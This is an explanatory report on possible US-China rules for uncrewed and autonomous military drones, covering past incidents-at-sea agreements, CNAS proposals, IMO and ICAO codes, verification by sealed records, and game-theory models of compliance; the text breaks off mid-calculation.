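Contact had recovered by the end of 2025. President Xi agreed in November 2023 to reopen military channels, and U.S. and Chinese officers met in Honolulu on November 18–20, 2025, under the 1998 agreement, according to *The United States Indo-Pacific Command hosted representatives from the People's Liberation Army* (Heraldez, 2025). Neither government seems to have publicized a later session by early December 2026. There should have been at least one if the twice-yearly schedule held, and a lack of publicity would not be a bad sign, since quiet meetings worked well with the Soviets. But outside observers cannot be sure the channel would stay open in a crisis over Taiwan.

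### Fists and clubs on the Indian border

India and China have several agreements meant to keep their disputed Himalayan border calm. Some limit the forces near it, and one from 1996 forbids either side from opening fire within two kilometers of the line that separates them. On June 15, 2020, soldiers fought there for hours in the dark with fists, stones and clubs. Neither side fired its guns, but at least 20 Indians and four Chinese died.

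The agreements failed to prevent a deadly clash, but CNAS suggests that they may still have saved lives by keeping soldiers from using firearms. We can't be sure, because two nuclear powers might have avoided gunfire even without a written rule against it. But soldiers fighting for their lives would normally use any guns they had access to, so the rule probably had some effect. It was also very simple, since a soldier knows whether he has fired and others in the valley can hear the shot.

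That September each side accused the other of firing warning shots. By 2024, according to CNAS, some Indians considered the agreements nearly meaningless because both armies regularly broke them.

It is encouraging for autonomous weapons that a limit on how forces fight can hold even after limits on where they go have failed. But soldiers who may not shoot can still resist by pushing and punching, while an armed drone has fewer choices. It may be able to block another craft or jam its radio, but if its designers gave it only missiles, it can either shoot or do nothing.

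### Ships beyond the reach of orders

Before radio, a warship at sea could go months without new instructions, much like an autonomous weapon that has lost contact. Governments still wanted their captains to seize enemy merchant ships without angering neutral countries, and prize law developed for this purpose. CNAS lists it among the successes of confidence-building at sea.

A captain who stopped a merchant ship had to examine its papers and cargo. If he thought he could lawfully seize it, he normally put some of his own sailors aboard and sent it to port, where a prize court heard the case. He and his crew received a share of the value only if the court approved the capture, and the owner could claim compensation if it did not. In 1898 the US Navy captured two fishing boats off Cuba. The Supreme Court ruled in 1900 that custom protected such boats and ordered the government to pay the owners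 the proceeds from their sale.

Governments could not supervise these captains, so they gave them a financial reason to behave and judged them afterward. Prize money cannot motivate a machine, but judging conduct afterward might still work. If a government knew that it would have to produce a drone's records and pay for wrongful damage, its officers would have a reason to be careful about where they sent the drone and what they allowed it to attack.

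The rules for submarines worked much less well. Under a 1930 treaty and a 1936 protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a safe place, unless the ship resisted or refused to stop. Germany, which had abandoned similar restraints in the First World War, accepted the protocol in 1936 but was ignoring it within months of the start of the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

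Submarines could hardly follow the rule and still be useful. On the surface, even a merchant ship with one gun could sink them, and they had no room for survivors. A merchant ship could also radio for help while the submarine waited. Following the rule meant giving up the submarine's main advantage, attacking unseen. The 1972 agreement required navies to give up much less, since it banned acts that neither navy needed, such as shining searchlights into the other's bridge.

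The 1972 agreement also applied in peacetime, when both sides wanted to avoid a fight. This comparison suggests that peacetime rules about distance and warnings are more likely to hold than a wartime ban on autonomous attacks, which would be fragile if the weapons proved decisive. The peacetime rules might well collapse once a war began, but they would be useful mainly for preventing accidental clashes before then.

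### No captain to hail

The 1972 agreement worked because both navies wanted fewer collisions and neither had to give up anything important. The rules covered behavior that each side could see in the other, and officers met privately every year to deal with violations. Rivals could arrange most of this for uncrewed craft too, but the agreement also relied on people aboard.

Its definition of a ship refers to a commissioned commander and a disciplined crew, and its definition of an aircraft covers only "manned" ones. The law of the sea likewise defines a warship partly by its commanding officer, as Ronzitti, a scholar of international law, explains. A government could argue that an officer on shore commands its drone boat, but a rival might disagree and treat the boat as having fewer rights than a warship. The 2014 Code does mention uncrewed aircraft, although CNAS thinks it would need updating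 for fully autonomous ones.

Captains can also talk to each other by radio. If a destroyer turns toward an American ship, the American captain can ask what it is doing, and may learn something from a hesitant reply. The operator of a remotely piloted boat could answer too, as long as the link worked and someone was listening on the right channel. An autonomous boat out of contact could send only a prepared message, which a rival would have little reason to trust.

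According to a paper for JIIA, a Japanese research institute, the 1972 agreement relied on the self-control of ships' commanders, who wanted to protect their careers and their lives. Those motives don't apply to a drone, and its owner has less to lose in a collision, so rival crews may feel freer to ram it or tow it away.

Recordings from uncrewed craft would leave officers less to argue about at the yearly meeting. A navy that found a fault in its drones could also correct all of them with one update, whereas a Soviet admiral could punish one pilot after a violation and hope that the others took notice. The rival navy couldn't see the update, however, and would have to judge it by how the drones behaved afterward.

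The navies would also have to reopen the question of how far apart to stay, which they avoided in 1972. Captains can judge on the spot what "well clear" means, but drones would need distances, or at least rules for calculating them. If each navy chose its own and kept them secret, one side's drone could be programmed to treat 500 meters as safe while the other side's was programmed to treat it as the start of an attack.

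## What would an agreement between rivals on autonomous systems say?

Two navies that don't tell each other what distance they consider safe may program their drones in ways that lead to a clash. They could avoid this by agreeing on a distance. In a 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" with common rules of this kind, mainly for aircraft and vessels. In 2024 CNAS published a more detailed plan by Tom Shugart, a retired US Navy submarine officer, for the United States and China.

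Horowitz and Scharre modeled their proposed agreement on the US-Soviet agreement of 1972. They think the new one could be less formal and need not be legally binding, but that governments should write it down so that each side knows what to expect.

### Behavior, notice and a hotline

The most important rules would cover how a machine behaves when it meets another country's forces, such as how far it stays from a warship or what warnings it gives. They are meant to make the machine predictable. A rival's crew can check compliance by watching whether a drone boat turns away in time, so the boat's owner can keep the software secret.

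Ideally, a country that broke the rules would hurt itself. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of the ban on refusing to take prisoners. An army that kills soldiers who surrender gives the remaining enemy soldiers a reason to fight to the death. A rule against blinding a drone's collision-avoidance cameras might work similarly, because the drone could then run into the ship that blinded it. The main difficulty is that many useful rules lack this property. If drones always give way to crewed vessels, for example, a rival can clear them out of a disputed area by steering fishing boats at them.

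The agreement could also have each military give notice before it sends autonomous systems into a disputed area. The rival's crews would then know what they might meet, and its officers could ask how the machines will behave. But notice reveals something about the sender's plans, and in disputed waters it can look like a request for permission. The United States would be especially wary of giving that impression, since it has long insisted that warships may pass through another country's territorial sea without notice. Both sides could instead give notice for a large region on equal terms, but a captain would learn less from it.

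Officers would also meet privately to discuss problems, as under the 1972 agreement, though China has often broken off such talks. They might also have a hotline for incidents as they happen, but it would help only if the officer who answers knows what is happening. When a drone has lost contact with its base, the rival crew watching it may know more about what it is doing than its owner does.

Rivals could also share information about less urgent incidents. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (2023) reports a suggestion for a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind chatbots, similar to existing public databases of accidents with civilian AI. A similar database for drones could help a navy learn that fog had caused errors in another country's software before the same thing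 happened to its own. But navies would probably be reluctant to describe faults that an enemy could exploit.

### Showing who is in control

Markings could show a crew whether software or a person is controlling an approaching craft. The CNAS paper suggests paint, flags, lights or a radio broadcast. Militaries already send signals like this, such as when a fighter pilot tips a wing to show another pilot the missiles underneath.

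The missiles make that signal believable, because a pilot without any cannot show them. A light that means "autonomous" is much easier to fake. A navy might switch it on aboard a remotely piloted boat to make others keep their distance, or to prepare an excuse for a planned collision. Markings are therefore useful only if both sides usually gain from being truthful.

Deciding what a marking should mean is also hard. A drone boat may follow an operator's commands in the morning, steer itself at noon and choose its own targets after jamming cuts the link. Operators have sometimes caused accidents by misunderstanding the automation in their own systems, and a foreign crew would know far less about those systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal that others trust but misunderstand could be more dangerous than no signal.

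They also suggest a simpler option, in which everyone understands that certain types of craft behave in certain ways. A navy might promise that one class of drone boat never carries weapons. The promise would not reveal who was steering, but a captain probably cares more about whether the boat can shoot and where it will go next. Ships already use horns to signal some of their movements. Under the international collision rules, one short blast means that a ship is turning to starboard (its right), and a drone can give the same signal.

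### Areas without autonomous weapons

Two countries could also keep autonomous systems out of places where they are likely to meet unexpectedly. CNAS gives demilitarized zones, airliner routes and waters claimed by more than one country as examples. The main difficulty is that the most dangerous places are often disputed, and a government that withdraws its drones from a disputed reef may seem to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore think such limits will work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some military rules for managing it.

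An agreement could also keep autonomous systems out of other countries' exclusive economic zones, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from a coast. The rule would formally apply to every country equally, but it would exclude American drones from the waters where the US Navy most wants to watch China. That would give Beijing much of what it wants, so Washington would probably refuse.

Shugart (2024), in *Uncrewed but Confident*, proposes a less demanding version. He does not expect the United States and China to agree on permanent zones, so he suggests they first define types of areas where uncrewed craft may operate only without weapons. During a crisis, one or both sides could then announce where the limit applied. Neither side would have to concede territory, and drones could still patrol and take pictures. But commanders would have to disarm their drones when they were most worried about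 an attack. If only one side announced a zone, the other might ignore it.

### Declare first, negotiate later

The 2024 CNAS plan covers all uncrewed vessels and aircraft, including remotely piloted ones, so nobody has to prove whether software is in control. Its time horizon is 5 to 15 years, and it has three steps, each building on the last.

The United States would first declare that its uncrewed craft will follow the existing agreements on encounters at sea and in the air. These are the 2014 memorandum with China, its 2015 supplement on aircraft and the multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Ideally, allies and partners that have accepted the Code would make similar declarations at the same time. The study recommends focusing on nine countries, including Japan, the Philippines, Australia and Indonesia. The United States would keep the right to suspend its promise at any time.

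Shugart says in Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* that the United States "likely isn’t giving away much" by making the declaration instead of trading it for a Chinese promise, because it would probably program its craft this way anyway. If so, the declaration would change American behavior very little, and its value would be in telling others what to expect. He also hopes that early adoption would put pressure on China and let the United States shape the debate, but he acknowledges that an American initiative could make China more suspicious.

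In the second step, the two countries would use their existing maritime talks to make small changes to their agreements. They would state explicitly that the rules cover uncrewed craft, and promise to follow existing international guidance as far as practicable until the civil rules are updated. Either country could suspend the changes.

These amendments are needed because the agreements assume that people are aboard. The 2014 memorandum, for example, takes its definition of a military vessel from two other documents. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account of the workshop where experts discussed a draft of the plan, notes that this definition seems to exclude uncrewed vessels. The table shows some of the gaps Shugart found, with possible changes. Some of these changes would probably have to wait for the third step.

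| Existing rule | Problem with uncrewed craft | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Military vessels follow the agreed behavior | The definition seems to leave out uncrewed vessels | Include them by name |
| Crews do not shine lights at a bridge or lasers at people | A drone has no one to dazzle, but can lose its cameras or control link | Protect sensors and links |
| Ships talk on the usual radio frequencies | A drone may not have the right equipment | Provide frequencies that work |
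| Nobody boards or salvages the other side's military craft without consent | A rival could argue that a drone boat does not count | Extend the rule to drones |
| Aircraft avoid collisions | The rules are ambiguous for uncrewed aircraft | Explain how they should avoid others |

A dispute over the fourth rule is easy to imagine. In December 2016, a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea, near the Philippines, and returned it several days later. The drone was unarmed and collected ocean data. China might be much less willing to return an armed one.

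Some Chinese officers may be open to negotiation. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, published an article calling for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI. He also used the 1972 agreement as an example. The CNAS study adds that Chinese military doctrine highly values keeping "effective control" of a crisis, which an accidental war would destroy. China's leaders might still reject this particular plan, especially if it seemed to legitimize American patrols near China's coast.

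### What the fuller agreement would add

The third step would be a more comprehensive agreement. According to the CNAS study, both sides would provide, "as feasible," working radio frequencies so that their uncrewed craft could communicate with crewed ones. A captain would then have someone to call, or would at least get an automatic reply. The phrase "as feasible" leaves an obvious loophole, but some small drones have no room for another radio.

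The two sides would also agree not to blind the sensors that uncrewed craft use to navigate and avoid collisions, or disrupt their control and communication systems. Shugart points out that the Russian pilots' treatment of the MQ-9 over the Black Sea would have violated the US-Russian incidents agreement if the drone had been crewed. This rule could be hard to follow because one camera may both steer a drone and aim its gun. A captain who feels threatened can't then disable the aiming without also disabling the steering. Warships also jam signals to protect themselves, and may accidentally cut a nearby drone's link.

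The plan includes a general promise to operate uncrewed aircraft in a way that minimizes hazards to others, which is about as vague as the term "well clear" was in 1972.

Shugart also wants a way to communicate that a craft has "gone rogue" and is no longer under effective control. The other side would then know, before any incident, that the craft's next maneuver may not be intentional. A ship that cannot maneuver as the rules require already gives a similar signal by showing two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. But a rogue drone might still be able to maneuver and simply fail to respond to orders, so it would need a different signal or a broader definition of the existing one.

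A drone can easily detect that it has received no message for five minutes. It is much harder for it to detect that its software has misidentified a boat, so a signal of this kind will miss many dangerous faults. A navy might also abuse the signal. Suppose a drone really loses control in one encounter out of 100, and that in 2 percent of the other encounters its owner turns on the signal to excuse an aggressive pass. The share of signals that are genuine is then

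0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.34

or about a third. After a few such encounters, a rival's captain would have little reason to believe the signal. The two countries could make lying more costly by requiring any craft that shows it to lock its weapons and leave the area if it can. A drone on an aggressive mission would then have to abandon the mission to use the excuse.

Another provision would prohibit both sides from using uncrewed ships, aircraft or undersea vessels to carry, deploy or employ nuclear weapons. A crew that disabled an unfamiliar drone would then not have to wonder whether it had attacked part of a nuclear force. The US Air Force might not object strongly. The 2021 CNAS paper reports that in 2016 the general who commanded its bombers said he liked having a "man in the loop" on nuclear missions. But an expert interviewed for the 2024 study warned that the rule might conflict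 with a Pentagon policy against discussing whether particular ships or aircraft carry nuclear weapons. Negotiators would also need to define "uncrewed aircraft" carefully, because nuclear cruise missiles have nobody aboard either. Horowitz and Scharre limit their version of the rule to craft that can return from a mission.

Finally, either side could exempt its uncrewed craft from all the measures except the nuclear one, at any time and for as long as it needed. This would make the agreement much easier to sign. Horowitz and Scharre worry that a country that restrains itself may suffer if its rival cheats, and that democracies are more exposed because they tend to keep their agreements. A right to suspend the rules would reduce that danger. But a Chinese commander who learned that the Americans had just suspended the rules might expect an attack. The two sides could require a day's notice,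 which would at least give diplomats time to ask for an explanation.

### The civil rules underneath

Both CNAS proposals build on the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea, which apply to warships as well as merchant ships. These rules were written for ships with sailors aboard and require every vessel to keep a lookout by sight and hearing, but they don't exempt drones. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned Autonomous and Remote Control Operations* reminds operators of such vessels that they must still follow the navigation rules.

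In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for cargo ships that operate autonomously or by remote control. The code, which took effect on July 1, is voluntary for now. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), a working group is due to start planning a trial period this month. Governments are expected to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, and it would enter into force in January 2032. Both dates have slipped since early 2024, when CNAS reported plans for a voluntary code in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. If Washington and Beijing wait for the civil rules before writing their own detailed ones, they could wait years.

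*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) explains that the code does not apply to warships, but it may still be useful to navies as a model. The code makes a ship's master responsible for the ship at all times, even if the master is on land. Rival navies could apply the same principle by naming an officer responsible for each drone boat, which would weaken the argument that the boat is not a proper warship because it has no commander. Legal status matters in the United States too. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* notes that the law treats the US Navy's uncrewed craft differently depending on whether they count as ships or vessels.

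Friedman finds some unsolved problems in an advanced draft of the code. The draft defines autonomous ships as able to operate without human assistance but also requires human oversight, and it does not fully explain how to reconcile the two. An accompanying draft resolution urges coastal states to admit ships that comply, but a ship covered in sensors might unintentionally gather information that affects a coastal state's security. Its passage might then no longer count as innocent under the law of the sea. During the negotiations, one state repeated that it had the right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. A government wary of autonomous cargo ships will presumably be much more wary of armed drone boats.

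China took part in the detailed work and submitted draft certificates for autonomous ships and the centers that control them. American and Chinese experts can therefore discuss some of the same technical problems at the IMO without calling it a military negotiation. These discussions might give the two navies shared definitions to start from, though they would not commit either navy to anything.

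The same IMO meeting also approved a new broadcasting system as an alternative to the one ships now use to report their identity and position. Its rules should take effect in January 2028. The new system can carry more data and check that a message is authentic, so false identities should become harder to broadcast. A drone boat could use it to announce that it is uncrewed and give a radio frequency for questions. However, navies often turn such broadcasts off to hide their ships, so an agreement would have to specify when a drone must keep broadcasting.

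European militaries have also worked on guidance for their own uncrewed vessels. The European Defence Agency's *Best Practice Guide for Unmanned Maritime Systems Handling, Operations, Design and Regulations* (2022) includes a code of conduct and a policy on how these vessels should sense and avoid others. Rivals could borrow from such guidance, though it comes from countries that are mostly allies.

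The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for flights between countries. In March 2021 it issued the first edition of a volume on the radio links that control remotely piloted aircraft. A 2023 regional paper from ICAO proposed a group of communications and frequency experts to prepare for applying it. But as of early 2024, according to CNAS, ICAO had only draft proposals for adapting the rules of the air to routine flights by uncrewed aircraft. Reliable control links would make remotely piloted aircraft less likely to lose contact with their pilots, but would do little for aircraft that choose their own maneuvers.

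The civil aviation treaty does not cover military aircraft, which only have to fly with due regard for the safety of civil ones. Military drones would therefore need their own agreement even if ICAO finished its work. That agreement could copy a signal from American airspace, where an uncrewed aircraft that loses its control link can transmit transponder code 7400 to alert controllers.

### A drone boat meets a destroyer

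A hypothetical encounter shows what the rules could change. An armed American drone boat is patrolling at night near a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. A Chinese destroyer detects it on radar 10 nautical miles ahead. The two vessels are heading directly toward each other, the destroyer at 20 knots and the boat at 10, so they will meet in 20 minutes.

Without an agreement, the captain radios the unknown vessel and gets no answer, because the boat has no voice radio. After eight minutes the ship and the boat are six miles apart. The captain suspects that someone is steering the boat at his ship, so he orders his crew to jam its control link. The American operators see their video stop and do not know whether the cause is an attack or a broken antenna. The boat is programmed to continue the patrol.

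Eight minutes later, the boat and the destroyer are two miles apart. The Chinese crew points a powerful searchlight at the boat and sees a gun. The light also blinds the boat's cameras. The software tries to avoid a collision using an old estimate of the destroyer's course, and turns the boat into the destroyer's path. The captain now sees an armed boat that ignored his calls and has just steered toward him, and he has less than four minutes to decide what to do.

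If he sinks the boat, the United States loses a machine. If he waits, the boat's software may classify the searchlight as the start of an attack, which would be worse. If it then fires at the bridge and kills sailors, China will have to decide whether the Americans intended it. The American government will know little more than the Chinese, because the jamming stopped the recording from reaching the boat's operators.

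Now suppose an agreement with most of these measures is in force. The United States gave notice the day before that uncrewed vessels would operate in the region. At ten miles, the boat is broadcasting that it is American and uncrewed, and giving a working radio frequency. The captain calls, and an operator on land replies that the boat will turn to starboard and pass two miles away. The captain does not jam the boat or shine the searchlight on it. Within a few minutes he sees on radar that it has turned.

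The link may still fail by accident. If it does, the boat shows the lost-control signal after two minutes without contact, locks its gun and slows down. The destroyer changes course to stay clear, while an American officer uses the hotline to say where the boat was going and when it should run out of fuel. The officers can compare recordings at their next meeting.

The rules work here because nobody wants a fight. If the Chinese captain instead had orders to remove foreign military vessels from what his government considers Chinese waters, he might use the notice to find the boat and the lost-control signal to choose when to capture it. The agreement would make clear that the capture was deliberate, which helps avoid a misunderstanding but could also make it harder for Washington to let the matter go.

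The CNAS plan also would not settle when the boat may fire. The study advises against agreements on a drone's rules for using force in an emergency, because a rival could not readily check those rules. The United States could still declare a shoot-second rule, but the Chinese captain would have to trust that the United States was following it.

### The exercise

To test the draft measures, CNAS held a workshop with a tabletop exercise, in which experts talked through a fictional crisis. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, ran the exercise. According to Founders Pledge, a charity that gave $100,000 to the project, the participants included current and former American policymakers, senior military officers, diplomatic experts, scholars and staff from leading AI companies. Some had recently held unofficial talks with Chinese experts,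 but the charity does not mention any Chinese officials among the participants.

The exercise took place in 2023 and was set in 2030. In the scenario, China was holding live-fire drills around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides deployed large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, boats and small submarines, and war seemed close. The organizers divided the participants into groups and told each to assume that a different set of confidence-building measures had been in place before the crisis. The groups then discussed how events might unfold.

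The participants' main conclusion, according to Breaking Defense, was that the United States and its allies should adopt the measures even if China refused to or broke its word. There is less confusion even if only one side's drones behave predictably. This reasoning most strongly supports the plan's first step, because the United States can take it without Chinese consent. But a rival that knows exactly how American drones will react can also exploit them. The CNAS study notes that an adversary might provoke an uncrewed craft just to observe its response.

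Shugart also writes that scenario exercises suggest the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when one or both sides might set them aside. He does not single out any particular measure. Governments may ignore the measures because they want to use drones to put pressure on each other. He calls an uncrewed craft a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a step between protesting and attacking people. A government that wants to look firm could destroy a rival's drone, and the rival could accept the loss more easily than the death of a crew.

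Lin-Greenberg's war games support this idea, so a rule protecting drones from interference has a drawback. It makes an accidental clash less likely, but it may also leave a government that wants to respond with fewer options short of attacking a crewed ship. A compromise would be to protect drones during ordinary patrols and let governments suspend the rules in a crisis, as the CNAS plan does. Suspension would remove many safeguards against accidents at the most dangerous time, although the rules might already have prevented the incident that would have started the crisis.

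The exercise is better evidence of how informed people, mostly from one side, think a crisis would go. It can't show how often rules would prevent an accident, because it was a single exercise and its participants knew they were there to evaluate the measures. The subject was also so new that one participant, according to Founders Pledge, believed people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before it. A useful next test would run the same crisis many times with Chinese and American players, changing one rule at a time.

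## Could rivals check such rules, and would they keep them?

Rivals can check some of the proposed rules by watching each other, but other rules depend on trust or on technology that has only been proposed. Checking matters less for rules that a state may keep out of self-interest even when nobody is watching.

### What an opponent can observe

The 2024 CNAS study sorts possible subjects of an agreement by whether a rival could easily check them. The table lists most of them, with some likely reasons for how the study sorts them.

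| Subject of the rule | Can a rival check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Yes | Radar and cameras |
| Conduct in routine encounters | Yes | Crews can watch and record it |
| Lights and markings | Yes | By eye |
| Broadcasts and voice warnings | Yes | Crews can compare them with what their own sensors show |
| Whether a craft is armed | Sometimes | By eye, if the weapons are on the outside |
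| Total number of craft in an area | Seldom | Small craft are easy to hide |
| Who owns or operates a craft | Seldom | Several countries may buy the same model, and contractors may run it |
| Whether software or a person is in control | No | The craft looks the same either way |
| When a craft will use force in an emergency | No | This depends on its programming or its operators' training |
| Whether it carries a nuclear weapon | No | The weapon may be inside |
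| How its owner would react to losing it | No | Intentions are hidden and can change |

Contractors make ownership especially confusing. Uncrewed Saildrone vessels, for example, have worked for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf region under a commercial contract. A captain who met one might not know whether a rule for military craft applied to it or which government to call.

Most of the encounter rules in the CNAS plan concern things that a rival can see. A rival cannot see whether uncrewed craft carry nuclear weapons, although the ban on them is the one measure that neither side could suspend. It also cannot see whether the craft follow a shoot-second rule. If a navy watches its rival's drones in 300 encounters and they keep the agreed distance every time, it can be fairly confident that they break the distance rule less than 1 percent of the time. But if nobody fired at the drones in those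 encounters, the navy has learned nothing about how they respond to fire.

A promise that nobody can check may do harm, because where trust is low, each side may suspect violations that never happened. CNAS warns that a government in a crisis could treat a violation as a reason to escalate, and that breaking one rule can weaken a state's willingness to keep the others.

### Sealed records

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, give the most detailed scheme for showing that a person controlled an attack. They designed it for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely piloted ones. Inspecting the software would not be enough to enforce such a treaty. Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that militaries would find this far too intrusive and could upload a different program as soon as the inspectors left.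 Inspectors could check a ban on all armed uncrewed craft much more easily, by looking for guns and bomb bays. But around 40 countries already have armed drones, and Altmann does not expect them to give these up soon.

The scheme therefore checks each attack after it has happened:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The weapon records when it fired.
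2. A computer turns each record into a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can work backward from the code to the record.
3. Devices called glass boxes, whose design is public, store the codes and the times. The box at the control station also sends its code to the box on the weapon, which shows that the two were in contact.
4. An international organization collects the codes during inspections or over a secure link. The military keeps the records.
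5. Months later, the organization can ask for the records of a particular attack and compute the codes again. If they match, nobody has altered the records.

The organization could check attacks at random or investigate suspicious ones, such as those in which a weapon reacted faster than a person could or a swarm split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, since militaries already record their remote attacks. Anyone who stole the codes would learn nothing useful from them.

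However, a matching code proves only that the record has not changed since the owner sealed it. A military that wanted to cheat could seal a misleading record, perhaps by letting software choose the targets while an operator pressed a button on cue. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is hard to prove a command came from a particular person. Even an honest record may not show whether that person exercised any judgment. A military could also keep some weapons secret and never fit them with glass boxes.

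Weapons that destroy themselves when they attack are also hard to check. Altmann suggests that they send their data to the control station beforehand, but the data could be missing the last seconds, when a drone might change targets. He writes that researchers still need to study cheating systematically and test the equipment.

Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, are more optimistic. They argue that records, routine inspections and national intelligence together would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile, partly because powerful autonomous weapons need a lot of testing, which would be hard to hide. That is plausible for a large swarm, but less so for new software on a cheap drone. If Ukrainian drones did kill soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, about two years passed before a public report appeared, though foreign intelligence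 agencies may have known sooner.

The seal itself may be the most useful part of the scheme for preventing accidental clashes. Altmann suggests that states could use sealed records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the codes. If two drones exchanged fire, each government might claim that the other side shot first. But if both drones had sent codes to a neutral country within seconds, neither government could edit its recordings afterward without being caught, and either could release them the same day instead of waiting months. The recordings might still conflict, because one drone may have falsely detected an attack, but experts could then look for a sensor error instead of arguing about forgery. This would not work if jamming had blocked the codes or a drone had sunk with its only recording.

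### Rules worth keeping without inspectors

States regularly respect some rules without any compliance checking. Gubrud and Altmann give the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers as examples. Whether an unchecked rule holds depends largely on what each side could gain by breaking it, as two simple games illustrate. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better for country A, and country B's position is the same.

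In the passing game, two drone boats approach each other head-on.

| | B turns right | B turns left |
|---|---|---|
| **A turns right** | 3 | 0 |
| **A turns left** | 0 | 3 |

If both turn right, they pass safely, but if one turns right and the other left, they collide. Like drivers on a road, neither country cares which side they choose, as long as they choose the same one. Once A expects B to turn right, A loses three points by doing anything else. A rule to turn right is therefore self-enforcing: each side wants to keep it as long as it expects the other to.

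In the hidden-weapons game, both navies promise to keep weapons off their small drones in a disputed strait, but either could hide a weapon inside a drone's hull.

| | B keeps the promise | B hides weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the promise** | 3 | 0 |
| **A hides weapons** | 4 | 1 |

The payoffs are the same as in the testing race when fielding first gives a large advantage, so both sides cheat and end up with 1 instead of 3. Compliance checking can change this by making cheating costly. Cheating gains A one point whether or not B cheats. If A's chance of getting caught is *d* and getting caught costs it *L* points, A should keep the promise when

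*d* × *L* > 1

If a government gains one point by breaking the rules and the penalty for getting caught is five points, inspectors have to catch more than one violation in five to deter cheating. If they catch only one in 50, the penalty has to be more than 50 points, and few governments would impose that over some small drones.

Many real rules fall somewhere between the two games, and some move from one to the other as relations change.

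| Proposed rule | Which game it resembles | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn the same way when meeting head-on | Passing | A collision hurts both sides |
| Use standard lights and radio frequencies | Mostly passing | Confusion hurts both, but a false signal may sometimes help one |
| Leave collision-avoidance cameras alone | Mostly passing | A blinded drone may hit the ship that blinded it |
| Shoot second | Passing in peacetime, hidden weapons as war approaches | Firing first becomes more valuable |
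| Give notice of deployments | Mixed | Notice prevents surprises, but secrecy helps with spying |
| Keep armed drones out of a disputed area | Hidden weapons | A side that secretly stays armed gains an advantage |

The old submarine rules failed because each navy gained more by attacking unseen than by keeping them. A self-enforcing rule, which each side gains by keeping, is preferable because it needs no inspectors and works even between governments that distrust each other. It also makes false accusations less likely, since neither side has much reason to suspect the other of breaking it. But such rules tend to be modest, and a rule about which way to turn does not settle who may patrol the strait.

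A state would also want to follow some rules whatever its rival did. In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre consider a promise that only humans will decide to launch nuclear weapons. A government that wants this for its own safety may not need to check that others do the same. They add that most states would sign such a promise only if it already matched their practice, so a cheat would gain little from the agreement. One exception is a country that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack. It might want a system that retaliates automatically, and might sign the promise and then cheat.

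### How a rival could abuse the rules

**False signals.** The simplest remedy for faked markings is to rely on signals that a rival can test, such as a broadcast position that a ship can compare with its radar. To make honest claims of malfunction more credible, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, suggest disclosing a system's known weaknesses in advance. If a navy has told its rival that its drones sometimes mistake cranes for guns in fog, and one later fires on a fishing boat in fog, the navy's explanation is easier to believe. As with sharing test methods, an enemy could exploit the information. A dishonest navy could also stage an accident to match a fault it had disclosed, though it would then have to admit that it kept using a drone it knew to be dangerous.

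CNAS uses the term "stimulative intelligence" for what a rival learns by provoking a drone. A rival testing five speeds and four kinds of boat, by day and by night, would need 40 approaches to cover every combination. Navies can provoke human crews too, but captains react differently from one another, whereas what a rival learns from one drone may apply to every drone with the same software.

A rival that tests a drone's reactions learns little from seeing it follow the agreed rules, because both sides already know them. A navy could load different software for wartime, so that a drone's peacetime reactions revealed less about how it would fight. But then the rival would also know less about what the drone might do in a crisis. Making the reactions partly random has a similar drawback, since the rules are meant to make drones predictable. Perhaps the best compromise is for drones to respond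 to a close approach in simple, publicly known ways, such as turning away, and to leave any use of force to a person.

**Attacks on uncrewed craft.** The passing game assumes that both sides want to avoid a collision. A large warship might ram a small drone boat with little damage to itself, so its captain has much less reason to follow the rule. The drone's owner could threaten to retaliate, but as the CNAS list shows, a rival cannot check whether the owner means it. Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that the rival might well ignore the threat.

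An agreement could discourage attacks without threatening force by requiring whoever damages a drone to pay for it. That should work for accidents, but a government that claims the waters would probably refuse to pay for a drone it had rammed on purpose.

**Rules that lapse in a crisis.** A repeated version of the hidden-weapons game shows why governments may drop the rules when war is close. Suppose that the two navies meet again and again, and that both will cheat forever once either discovers a violation. Cheating now gains one point but costs two points at every later meeting, because each side then gets 1 instead of 3. If *p* is the chance that peace lasts until the next meeting, the expected number of later meetings is *p*/(1 − *p*), so keeping the promise is better when

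2*p*/(1 − *p*) > 1, or *p* > 1/3

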